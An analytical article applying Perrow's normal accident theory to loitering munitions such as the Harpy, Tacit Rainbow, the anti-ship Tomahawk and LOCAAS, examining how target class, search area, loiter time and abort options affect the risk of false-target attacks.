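# Loitering munitions and accident risk: how target class, search area, loiter time and abort options change a strike system

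## How search-and-strike weapons work, and how Perrow charts accident risk

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that can wait over an area before it dives on a target. It can circle like a drone for minutes or hours while its sensors scan the ground, but it attacks only once, like a missile, because the attack destroys it. Israeli engineers began developing the best-known early model, the Harpy, in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. Manufacturers have since built versions to attack vehicles and people, some light enough for an infantry soldier to carry. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 models and counts at least 16 states that had acquired them.

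Some loitering munitions are search-and-strike weapons. The crew sends a search-and-strike weapon to an area without designating a target. The weapon searches the area and attacks what matches its target profile, a stored sensor description such as a radar signal or a vehicle's shape. If nobody has to approve the attack, it is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its crew can expect it to attack a certain kind of object somewhere in the area, but does not know which object or when.

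A search-and-strike weapon can fail in ordinary ways, such as when its engine stops. The more troubling failure is a false-target attack, in which the weapon attacks an object that matches the target profile but is not an intended target. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied reactors, tankers and chemical plants and developed a theory of why small faults become disasters in some technical systems. Paul Scharre and John Borrie later applied the theory to autonomous weapons. When the theory is applied here, the system consists of the munition, its launch crew and any link between them. The enemy, the weather and bystanders are part of its environment.

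### One flight, from launch to impact

Before launch, the crew marks out an area and loads it into the munition, which then flies there along a stored route or by satellite coordinates. Software does much of the flying, even when a person aims the munition. The Polish firm WB Group advertises modes in which its Warmate follows a set route, circles an area, flies straight ahead in the direction of the camera, or descends slowly while the operator picks out a target.

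The munition starts searching once it is over the area. An anti-radar munition carries a radio-frequency seeker that picks up emissions, while others carry cameras for visible light or infrared. The munition detects an object when it stands out from the background, such as a pulse above the noise or a warm patch on a cold field. Identification is a later step, in which the onboard computer or a person at a screen compares the readings with a description of the target. The computer's description is called the target profile, and the readings match if they resemble it closely enough to meet a threshold that someone set beforehand.

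Commitment is the point at which the munition stops searching and one object becomes the target. Until then, it can circle and look again. Afterwards it dives, and the warhead explodes a short time later.

Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, likens these weapons to mines in the air, explosives that react to anything with the right characteristics, but only while the fuel or battery lasts. Atherton also describes several sources of error. Unusual weather can defeat the camera, the image-processing algorithm can mistake a tree for a person or a person for a tree, and the program that controls the approach can misjudge the distance. Tests before deployment can catch some of these faults, but an enemy can cause others by feeding the sensors misleading data.

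### Where a person chooses the target

In a remotely piloted munition, the operator finds an object in a video feed, decides what it is and steers the aircraft into it. The operator can change that decision until impact, as long as the link holds. With a terminal lock, the operator still picks the object, but onboard tracking then steers the weapon into it, even if the link fails. With a weapon that selects its own target, the crew chooses a class of object and an area, then launches the weapon and doesn't have to make any further choices. The crew may or may not have a link for calling off the attack.

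| Step | Remotely piloted | With a terminal lock | Selects for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Operator or autopilot | Operator or autopilot | Autopilot |
| Search and detection | Operator, on video | Operator, on video | Sensors and software |
| Comparison | Operator, by eye | Operator, by eye | Software, against the target profile |
| Commitment | Operator | Operator, who sets the lock | Software |
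| Dive | Operator steers over the link | Onboard tracking steers | Onboard guidance steers |

Many products fall between these columns. Bode and Watts adapt a five-level scale of human involvement from Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist. At the first level, a person deliberates about a specific target before the attack. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets the system has generated. At the third, a person approves a target the system has identified, and at the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto an attack. At the fifth, nobody takes a direct part.

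The usual shorthand for such levels is whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but it can be unreliable. On the ladder, approving a target that the machine has found counts as "on the loop". Yet manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as "in the loop", even though, as Bode and Watts report, they describe an operator who authorises strikes on targets that the system has designated. It is safer to ask who picked out the object and what that person could see.

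An operator who has a few seconds and a small picture may approve whatever the software proposes. Bode and Watts argue that human control over specific attacks can then become more nominal than meaningful. They rely on open-source material, including manufacturers' claims, and concede that it shows little about how crews use the weapons in practice. They could not verify whether or when anyone had used the autonomous mode of the Harpy or its successor, the Harop.

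### The four settings

A setting is a limit that designers or users fix before launch. Target class is the kind of object the weapon may attack. Search area is the ground it may search for one. Loiter time is how long it may keep looking. The abort option is any means by which an operator or the weapon itself can stop an attack after launch.

Commanders have long used limits of this kind to keep the effects of their weapons predictable. In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross sorted these limits into three groups: limits built into the weapon, such as the types of target it can attack; limits on where and for how long it operates; and arrangements for human supervision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots grouped them in much the same way.

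Each setting varies widely. Atherton gives loiter times from about 15 minutes for the Switchblade, a small munition that American soldiers and marines carry, to six hours for the Harop. An abort option may be a command on the operator's console or a rule in the weapon's software. Bode and Watts call the command a "wave-off" and give the example of a non-combatant who enters the area after the system has detected a target. A munition with a link to its operator needs at least one software rule, the loss-of-link default, which determines whether the weapon continues, aborts or destroys itself when contact is cut.

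The risk a setting creates depends on where the weapon is used. A target profile that matches any tracked vehicle carries little risk during a tank battle in an empty desert, but a great deal over farmland at harvest time. Bode and Watts, drawing on the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, give three sources of unpredictability: the complexity of the task, the complexity of the environment, and the number of systems working together. Target class mainly affects the complexity of the task, and search area mainly affects that of the environment. Loiter time does not fit under either one alone, because a longer flight gives the environment more time to change.

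### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow's starting point was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when more than half of a reactor core melted. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes it to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the four produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

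Perrow defines a system accident as harm from several failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw. In a component-failure accident, one part fails and the damage follows a path that people can trace and could have guarded against. *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999) counts design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment as components, and Perrow expects all of them to fail at some time. He thought system accidents were rare, but called them "normal" because, in his view, they follow from the character of certain systems and trying harder will not rule them out.

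He also used the label sparingly. He did not apply it to the *Challenger* space shuttle, Bhopal chemical plant, Chernobyl reactor or *Exxon Valdez* tanker accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. By that standard, most false-target attacks would probably count as component failures. If a munition hits a tractor because its target profile was too loose, the failed component is the design.

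A system accident would need a more complex combination of faults. Suppose that jamming shifts a munition's position fix by a few kilometres, so that it searches outside its assigned area, where a civilian radar transmits in the band of the target profile. The crew's display relies on the same faulty fix and shows the munition inside its area. Engineers know a remedy for each of these faults, but the crew sees no sign of any of them.

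Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add a case that Perrow neglected, in which parts interact unsafely even though none has failed. This matters for weapons because a seeker can perform exactly to its specification and still guide the warhead to the wrong object.

### Interactive complexity

Perrow's first axis, interactive complexity, measures how far parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators do not see or understand in time. One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts had the wreck in the wrong place, and its listed depth dated from a time when the river was high. The wreck happened to gash the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked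 past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

Hours later a trained fire party opened a door, met a series of explosions and withdrew, believing that the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions actually came from three small "empty" gas tanks behind the door, which had burst in the heat. Nobody had designed a connection between the hull, the pump room, the engines and a few stored tanks, but they affected one another because they were close together.

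Perrow lists eight markers of complexity, proximity among them. Four others carry over to a strike system without much forcing.

A common-mode link exists where one part serves several functions, so a single fault disrupts them all. A munition has such a link if it uses one satellite-navigation receiver both to follow its route and to locate the boundary of its search area. If the receiver gives a wrong position, both functions will be off by the same error, so checking one against the other will not reveal the fault.

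Feedback means that the results of a process return to it as inputs. For example, if one munition sets a vehicle on fire, the burning vehicle becomes a new heat source for the next munition's infrared camera.

Indirect information means that operators work from instruments and cannot observe the process itself. A distant launch crew sees the target only as a small video image, if the weapon sends any image.

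Perrow uses the term "limited understanding" for processes that people can run without fully knowing why they work, and his usual example is chemistry. Image-recognition software trained on examples raises a similar difficulty, which Holland Michel calls the "black box" problem. An operator can watch what the software does without learning the logic behind it.

Perrow distinguished complexity from sophistication. He calls the production of F-16 fighters linear, though it is far from simple, because its steps follow a planned and visible order. He counts a university as complex, though it has little advanced machinery. So a munition full of advanced electronics need not score high on this axis, and a crude one may. He also held that even the most linear system has one source of complex interactions, its environment, which affects many parts at once. This matters more for a search-and-strike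 weapon than for most machines, because the weapon enters unfamiliar surroundings that depend on its search area, whereas a factory stays in surroundings its operators know.

### Tight coupling

The second axis, tight coupling, is how little slack, delay or substitution a process allows once it has begun. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it starts. Perrow gives more detailed markers. The process cannot wait until someone attends to it, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff, and the only buffers and substitutes are those that designers built in beforehand.

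In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. Even at Three Mile Island, which Perrow regards as tightly coupled, staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed for the purpose. One failed rather quickly, but the other ran for days. Once a munition has left its launcher, its crew can't improvise like this. They can't replace a part or have a person do the work of a faulty sensor. Only a feature that a designer included and somebody enabled before the flight can still stop the attack.

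Most of these markers fit the dive closely. They fit the search much less well because a loitering munition, unlike a process in a chemical plant, can wait. The wait counts as slack only if an operator can use it. An operator with a working link and a clear picture can use another ten minutes over the area to notice a mistake. Without a link, more objects pass beneath the sensor in those ten minutes, and no one gets another chance to intervene. Loiter time and the abort option therefore have to be judged together on this axis.

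Writers on accidents define coupling differently. Dulac and colleagues define a tightly coupled system as one whose parts have many close links, so that a change in one quickly alters the others, and they conclude that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Perrow treats tight coupling and interactive complexity as separate qualities and gives examples of systems that have one without the other. His markers of coupling concern time and slack. His version is more useful for a single munition, because one setting may both loosen the timing and add connections.

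### The chart, and what it takes to move one system on it

Perrow placed industries and organisations on a chart with these two axes. One civilian example from each quadrant illustrates the chart.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

When a dam gives way, engineers can understand what happened, but they cannot isolate the failure or delay the water. A post office handles mail in a simple sequence and can leave a sack until the next day. Unexpected interactions are common in a university but do little harm, because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant combines hidden interactions with a process that cannot be delayed, and Perrow expects system accidents in this quadrant.

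Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists weapon systems among complex and tightly coupled systems but doesn't say which weapons. His chart includes military early warning and accidents with nuclear weapons, but not munitions that search an area.

Perrow ranked whole industries by judgement. His axes have no units, though he insisted that complexity and coupling are matters of degree. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports the criticism that the theory has imprecise definitions and no criteria for quantifying complexity. Sammarco looked for measures that engineers could apply to the written requirements of a single computer system before it is built. Perrow praised work by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and, in his view, supported the theory. Neither effort dealt with weapons. Changing one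 strike system's search area or loiter time and judging which way it moves along each axis therefore extends Perrow's method. At most, this can show the direction of the change and the reasons for it, not an accident rate.

Perrow's own work gives some support for the extension. He thought that air traffic control had once been more tightly coupled, and that separation rules and narrow lanes had loosened it. Dulac and colleagues explain that controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit the handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm. A search area with a firm boundary resembles a sector, and an operator with time to call off a strike resembles a controller with time to turn an aircraft. The comparison is limited because pilots cooperate with controllers, whereas the people under a munition may be jamming it, hiding from it or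 unaware that it is there.

Perrow also saw no clear way to settle who should make decisions in a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling favours central control, because events move fast and only the top has a view of the whole, but complexity favours the people closest to the process, who alone can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults. A search-and-strike weapon without a link to an operator is controlled entirely from the centre, because whoever fixed the settings made every human decision in advance. Nobody is close to the event when it departs from the plan. A link lets an operator take part in the decision, but Atherton notes that requiring human approval removes much of the weapon's military value where the enemy disrupts communications, which is where commanders most want to use it.

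Perrow and his critics agree that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues, who describe this accident, fault Perrow for treating redundancy as the only engineering remedy. They recommend removing hazards and unnecessary connections before adding protective equipment. Narrowing the target class or shrinking the search area removes possible interactions without adding hardware, whereas an abort link needs a radio, a display, a trained operator and a default action for when the link is lost, each of which can fail.

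## 1980s and 1990s: weapons limited to one class of target

The first loitering munitions had a very narrow target class: radars of listed types, and only while they were transmitting. Air forces wanted such a weapon because they had lost aircraft to surface-to-air missiles. The United States lost more than 200 this way in Vietnam alone, according to Atherton's article for Brookings. A missile battery needs its radar to find and track aircraft, so American crews attacked the radars with missiles that homed in on radar emissions. The North Vietnamese defeated these missiles by switching the radars off and on, as the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow* explains.

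A homing missile is in the air for only a few minutes, so defenders can keep their radars off for that long. If a weapon circles for an hour or more, they must either transmit and risk an attack or stay off the air and let the enemy's bombers through. The attacker gains either way, which is why Air Power Australia, a website on air warfare, calls one such design a "harassment weapon". The long loiter time was meant to outlast the radar crew, and it gave nobody on the attacking side more time to check the target.

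### Tacit Rainbow and the Harpy

Tacit Rainbow, the "harassment weapon", was a small jet-powered missile that Northrop developed for the US Air Force from 1981. Bombers and fighters were to launch it in swarms ahead of the main attack. Each missile would cruise to a set position, circle there and search for radar emitters that planners had programmed into it. If a radar went silent, the missile could keep patrolling until the radar came back on. The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow* gives a claimed flight time of 80 minutes.

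The Pentagon cancelled Tacit Rainbow in 1991, before any unit had received the missile. The reasons on record are cost, reliability and management, not the risk of hitting the wrong radar. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) found that the Air Force began full-scale development four years before it issued a clear statement of what the missile had to do. *Electronic Warfare* (1991), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that the missile had proved unreliable in tests.

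Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) put a weapon of this kind, the Harpy, into service. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) dates its unveiling to the early 1990s, and the database entry *IAI Harpy* dates its first flight tests to 1989. In its brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), IAI claims more than 40 years of operational experience in the field, which is hard to reconcile with either date.

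A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship. IAI says the crew needs no prior intelligence on the target's location. The aircraft flies to its area and patrols. When its seeker, a wideband radio receiver, picks up a signal, the onboard computer compares it with a stored list of radar types. If the signal matches, the Harpy turns towards the source, dives and explodes; otherwise it keeps patrolling. Nobody approves the attack, and IAI describes the weapon as "fully autonomous".

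Atherton (2021) compared the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM detonates about 4.5 minutes after launch and travels about 55 miles. The Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles. It can therefore fly five to six times as far as HARM but stay in the air about 33 times as long.

Published figures for the Harpy differ widely. The database entry gives a range of only 200 kilometres, or about 125 miles, and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour. An aircraft flying at that speed for 2.5 hours covers roughly 290 miles, so Atherton's distance probably includes the circling. The database may give the distance from launcher to target. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, an undated sales page, advertises missions of up to nine hours. That figure may be for a newer model, since Deagel, another weapons database, lists an upgraded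 Harpy from 2016 or 2017 with longer range and endurance.

Because the Harpy flies for longer than a homing missile, it depends more on its target class to avoid attacking the wrong thing. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains the difference. A person fires a homing missile at a particular target, and the seeker has so little time and such a limited field of view that this target should be the only match it can find. Most of the discrimination therefore comes from where and when the person fires. The Harpy's crew doesn't know which radar the weapon will attack, so they have to rely on the stored list and the choice of area to rule out the wrong targets.

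### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy applied a similar idea to ships with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which it fielded in the early 1980s to hit Soviet warships 250 nautical miles away or more. According to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog history that takes most of its targeting details from Norman Friedman's book *Network-Centric Warfare*, no sensor on the firing ship could find and identify a target at that distance, and nobody could update the missile in flight. The Navy instead pooled reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders, then estimated where each ship had gone since the last report. The delay between sensor and firing ship fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than one, but in an hour a warship moving at 30 knots can still travel 30 nautical miles in any direction.

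The anti-ship Tomahawk had to allow for the target ship's movement after launch. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, writes that the crew fired the missile along a bearing, with an estimated range to the target. If the missile reached the end of that leg without detecting a target, it began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an online missile reference, describes a serpentine search path, during which a passive receiver scanned for enemy emissions and an active radar was used to lock on to a ship. Because the search used fuel, Naval Gazing puts the effective range at about 250 nautical miles, although the missile could otherwise have flown 450.

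If the missile simply attacked the first ship it detected, it might hit the wrong warship or a merchant vessel. To prevent this, the designers used the passive receiver to pick out the radar emissions of the desired type of ship. It worked only if the target was transmitting, though ships tend to do so once they detect incoming missiles. Naval Gazing also mentions reports that engineers had wired the receiver to recognise just one radar, the height-finder on the Soviet Union's two *Moskva*-class helicopter carriers.

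Doubts about ship identification arose before the missile entered production. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) reported that the Navy found in its 1978 tests and exercises that its ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was "seriously limited", with ship identification among the weakest parts.

A simulation from the 1980s, which Naval Gazing describes, gives the only numbers on what the missile might have hit.

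| Result | Missiles | Share of 139 fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the intended ship | 17 | 12% |
| Hit another enemy ship | 53 | 38% |
| Hit a neutral ship | 8 | 6% |
| No hit reported | 61 | 44% |

The eight hits on neutral ships were false-target attacks by any standard. The 53 hits on other enemy ships were also errors if the commander meant to sink a particular cruiser, but most were successes if any Soviet warship would do. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent of missiles to hit the original target, and the result caused great dissatisfaction. Naval Gazing rates the result more favourably because half the missiles hit an enemy ship. The blog doesn't give the number of neutral ships in the simulation. The share of hits on neutral ships depends heavily on that number, so the simulation's figure of one in ten can't be applied to a real sea.

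The missile's defenders argued that the constant threat of attack from ships far beyond the horizon would disrupt the Soviet fleet even if few missiles hit. That argument lost its force when the Cold War ended. The Navy never fired the missile in combat, withdrew it in the mid-1990s (Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM* gives 1994) and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. A forum comment under *The Anti-Ship Missile Gap* cites the lack of positive target identification as another reason for the withdrawal. The comment is a weak source, but it fits the doubts that GAO had recorded. Distrust of the missile and the loss of the main enemy probably both contributed, but these sources don't show which mattered more.

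The tracking system proved more useful than the missile. During the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition used the same kind of data to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels while it enforced the blockade of Iraq. Boarding parties then searched the hold. An uncertain track was good enough for this work because an error meant a wasted trip, whereas an error in a track followed by a missile could sink a neutral ship.

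### Fewer triggers, but indirect information

Narrowing the target class lowers interactive complexity only to the extent that the target profile excludes other objects. The reduction is large for a seeker that homes in on radar signals, because tractors, buses and cooking fires don't transmit them and so can't trigger an attack. Cloud affects this seeker less than it affects a camera. A burning vehicle can't become a false target for the next munition, as it might with an infrared seeker. Excluding an object also removes every unplanned sequence it could have started, which moves the system towards the linear side of Perrow's chart.

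Limiting a weapon to radars still leaves the problem Perrow called indirect information. An emission is evidence that a radar of some type is transmitting from a certain direction, but it doesn't show whose radar it is or who is near it. The signal would be the same if two neighbouring states had bought the same model, if one army were using a set it had captured from the other, or if an army had parked its radar next to a clinic.

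People who approve attacks often rely on indirect information too. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range without an image of it, based on a combination of its altitude and speed, its response to an electronic identification signal, and the general situation. If one of these cues is wrong, another may contradict it, a check that is missing from a weapon that relies on a single cue.

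A single cue is also easier to imitate. The misleading data that Atherton warns of could make a munition crash away from its target, or even return to its launch site.

A stored target list can also cause a common-mode failure, in which many missiles make the same error. Tacit Rainbow was meant to be launched in swarms, and planners would presumably have loaded many missiles from the same file of enemy emitters. If an analyst had entered a friendly radar by mistake, every missile with that file would have carried the error. Launching more missiles would have repeated the mistake, and comparing the missiles' decisions would not have exposed it.

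A weapon that recognises too few targets loses military value. If the reports about the *Moskva* class are right, the anti-ship Tomahawk's receiver could recognise so few ships that it was nearly useless for identifying the rest of the Soviet fleet. A radar missing from the Harpy's or Tacit Rainbow's list can still guide missiles against the attacker's aircraft. Commanders therefore have a reason to add doubtful entries, and the people who bear the risk of a false match have no say in the list.

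### No more time to correct an error

Narrowing the target class does not loosen tight coupling, because the time between a match and the impact does not depend on how many entries the stored list has. A shorter list should produce fewer wrong matches, but the crew is no more able to stop one when it happens. The Harpy's crew has no part in the attack after launch, so even a long interval would not help.

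Choosing radars as the target class can shorten the time between detection and attack. Boaz Levy, an IAI executive, said in Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that the company had designed the Mini Harpy, a later and smaller model, for moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. It waits for the target to appear and destroys it within seconds. A weapon for such targets has to commit quickly, because the target may disappear during a pause to confirm the match.

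Loitering also makes switching off a radar less effective as a defence. A crew under attack from an early homing missile could switch off and perhaps survive, whether or not the missile was meant for them. A loitering weapon can circle until they transmit again, so switching off only postpones the attack. A neutral crew that didn't know the weapon was there would have no reason to switch off.

A narrow target class therefore moves a strike system along only one of Perrow's axes, the one for interactions. It puts the Harpy closer to the dam in his chart, which has fairly linear interactions and tight coupling. Accidents should be less frequent and easier to explain afterwards, but no easier to interrupt.

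### Whether simple weapons are safe

Defenders of weapons like the Harpy can argue that they are safe because they are simple. The best evidence for this is the CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored in deep water. Its sonar ignored surface ships and compared other sounds with the acoustic signature of a submarine. When it found a match, the mine released the torpedo without human approval. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack "extremely low", because there were no civilian objects at that depth and allied submarine crews would know where the mines were and avoid them.

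CAPTOR had no abort option in Work's account, and it was as tightly coupled as the Harpy. If he is right, a weapon does not need time for correction when almost nothing except its intended target can set it off. The same reasoning partly supports the Harpy, because air-defence radars are military equipment and far less numerous than vehicles, and an engineer can inspect a list of signals more easily than software trained on images. Human judgement is also imperfect. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and people made most of those mistakes.

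A simple weapon can still be used in a complicated situation. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a mine and a toaster both use very simple mechanical switches, yet carry radically different risks. A landmine has fewer parts than any loitering munition and can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Perrow held that unplanned interactions can enter even linear systems through their surroundings, and the same applies to these weapons. CAPTOR's safety came largely from its surroundings. The anti-ship Tomahawk also had a single class of target, but it searched a sea that merchant ships used.

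| Weapon | What had to match | What else might match | What kept the others safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | Sound of a submarine | Allied submarines | Their crews knew where the mines were |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Radar echo of a ship, with its emissions if it was transmitting | Merchant ships and other warships | A flight path planned to avoid reported shipping |
| Harpy | Radar signal on a stored list | Friendly, neutral or civilian radars with a similar signal | The list itself and the choice of area |

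IAI's later products also seem to be evidence against the claim. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* describes the Harop, a larger successor with a camera through which an operator selects targets. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises a camera, the ability to abort and attack again, and a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. The Mini Harpy attacks stationary and moving targets "of all types", and a wider class needs a better check, so these features don't amount to an admission that the original Harpy was unsafe. IAI also still sells the Harpy as fully autonomous.

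The Harpy's operational record does not settle the matter either. IAI claims unmatched combat success in its brochure but gives no details, and Bode and Watts could not verify whether anyone had used the autonomous mode. An absence of known accidents would be weak evidence of safety if the weapon had rarely flown in that mode. It is also unclear why there are so few such weapons. CNAS's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) noted that the Harpy's technology was decades old and not particularly sophisticated, and asked why it was the only wide-area weapon of its kind in use. Commanders' distrust is one possible reason, and the case of the anti-ship Tomahawk supports it, but Tacit Rainbow's reported problems were reliability, cost and management.

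On this evidence, a simple weapon's response to a signal is easier to predict, but its safety depends on what else can produce that signal. CAPTOR stayed in one stretch of deep water, so its designers could work out what else there might trigger it. The Harpy flies for several hours, so its crew has to account for every radar within the seeker's reach during the flight, including any that arrive or switch on after launch.

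## 1990s and 2000s: search area, loiter time and the arithmetic of false targets

A parked tank emits no signal as distinctive as a radar's, so an anti-tank weapon that searches for its own targets has to pick out a tank's shape among lorries, farm machinery and wrecks. In the 1990s the US Air Force set out to develop such a weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). FlightGlobal described it as a 45-kilogram winged munition with a small jet engine, a laser-radar seeker and automatic target recognition. A laser radar measures distances with pulses of light, and software can use those distances to work out an object's shape and compare it with a target profile.

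The LOCAAS programme began in the mid-1990s as an anti-armour weapon for bombers and soon became a general-purpose one, according to the online missile reference *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*. The aim, according to a briefing slide published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was a single munition for all mobile ground targets, a far wider target class than the Harpy's. FAS also reports that the powered version could fly for up to 30 minutes and search 33 square nautical miles, or about 113 square kilometres.

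The journalist Graham Warwick reported that in an early test, an unpowered version released 1.8 kilometres away selected a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets. Lockheed Martin said it would have hit the launcher directly if it had carried a warhead. The seeker could evidently tell one military shape from another at short range, but the test could not measure how often it would mistake a civilian vehicle, such as a milk tanker, for a launcher while searching 100 square kilometres of farmland.

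In the early 2000s, analysts at the Air Force Institute of Technology in Ohio studied how many weapons would reach their targets. They treated an attack on the wrong object mainly as a wasted weapon, but the same mathematics can be used to calculate the risk to whatever the weapon attacks by mistake.

### The false-target attack rate

In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) used the false-target attack rate, the average number of wrong attacks per square kilometre that a weapon would make if it could keep searching after each one. Jacques calculates it by multiplying the density of objects that could fool the software by the chance that the software accepts any one of them as a target. One such object per square kilometre with a 1 in 100 chance of error gives a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre, as does one object per ten square kilometres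 with a 1 in 10 chance of error.

The false-target rate depends on the search area as well as the weapon. Jacques expects a far lower rate for a Scud launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection. Engineers can estimate the software's chance of error by mounting the seeker on an aircraft and flying it over test objects, but somebody still has to estimate the density of misleading objects in each new search area.

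### One warhead, one real target

Suppose a weapon with one warhead sweeps an area of A square kilometres once. The area contains one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in it. Let α be the false-target attack rate and R the chance that the software recognises the real target when the weapon reaches it.

To attack the real target, the weapon must first get that far without attacking anything else. Divide the x square kilometres it has covered into n small patches. The chance of a wrong attack in each patch is αx/n, so the chance of passing them all is (1 − αx/n)^n, which approaches e^(−αx) as the patches shrink. The real target may lie anywhere between the start of the sweep and the end, so the chance of reaching it is the average of e^(−αx) for x from 0 to A. That average is (1 − e^(−αA))/(αA), and multiplying it by R gives the chance of success:

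P(real target attacked) = R(1 − e^(−αA))/(αA)

The weapon finishes its flight without attacking only if it crosses the whole area without a wrong attack and also fails to recognise the real target:

P(no attack) = (1 − R)e^(−αA)

The remaining probability is the chance of a false-target attack. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives the same three probabilities, although it uses α for the density of misleading objects alone. Jacques's earlier formula for the probability of reaching the target is also the same. He compared his formulas for two munitions with a simulation, and the results differed by no more than 5.5 per cent. That agreement supports the algebra but is weak evidence about real weapons, because the simulation rests on nearly the same assumptions.

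For illustration, suppose that α is 0.01 and R is 0.9. These values are not measurements of LOCAAS or any other weapon. The last column shows what happens if the real target has left or was never there.

| Area searched | Real target attacked | No attack | False-target attack | False-target attack with no real target present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 86% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 km² | 57% | 4% | 39% | 63% |
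| 500 km² | 18% | 0.1% | 82% | 99% |

The sensor and software are equally good in every row. The weapon does worse over a larger area because it passes more misleading objects before reaching the real target, and accepting just one is enough for it to fail. Over 500 square kilometres it almost always attacks something. LOCAAS's advertised search area of 113 square kilometres is close to that in the middle row. In Jacques's own example, which covers 50 square kilometres, the chance of destroying the target drops quickly once the rate exceeds 0.01.

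The risk of attacking a false target is highest when the search area contains no real one, because the munition has no real target to use its warhead on. A planner who acts on an old report therefore risks both missing the target, which may have left, and attacking something else.

### Rejecting the wrong object

A better chance of recognising the real target does little to prevent attacks on false targets. In the 100-square-kilometre example, recognising the real target every time would lower the chance of a false-target attack only from 39 to 37 per cent, while halving the false-target attack rate would lower it to 23 per cent.

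Kress, Baggesen and Gofer (2006), in *Probability Modeling of Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)*, reached a similar conclusion for a group of aircraft with one weapon each. They name the Harpy and LOCAAS as examples of disposable UCAVs. In their base case, eight aircraft search among 12 objects, eight of them real targets, and destroy an average of 54 per cent of the real targets. Raising the chance of recognising a real target by a fifth, from 0.70 to 0.84, increases that figure to 56 per cent, while the same proportional rise in the chance of rejecting a wrong object, from 0.80 to 0.96, increases it to 64 per cent.

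This comparison is uneven because the second change removes four-fifths of the wrong acceptances, while the first removes fewer than half of the missed targets. Kress and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by varying each chance from 0.5 to 1, and rejection still mattered more. They explain that a weapon can return to a target it has passed over but can't undo an attack. Part of rejection's advantage comes from their assumption that no aircraft runs out of fuel before it attacks or fails, since a weapon that makes only one sweep can't return to a target it missed.

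Designers can reject more wrong objects by raising the threshold for a match, but the weapon then misses more real targets. Kish and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a weapon that would encounter 25 misleading objects, on average, in a full sweep. The threshold that gives the best chance of hitting the real target, 54 per cent, also gives a 32 per cent chance of a false-target attack. If the planner caps the chance of a false-target attack at 20 per cent, the best possible chance of a hit falls to 48 per cent, so the cap reduces hits by about a tenth and wrong attacks by more than a third.

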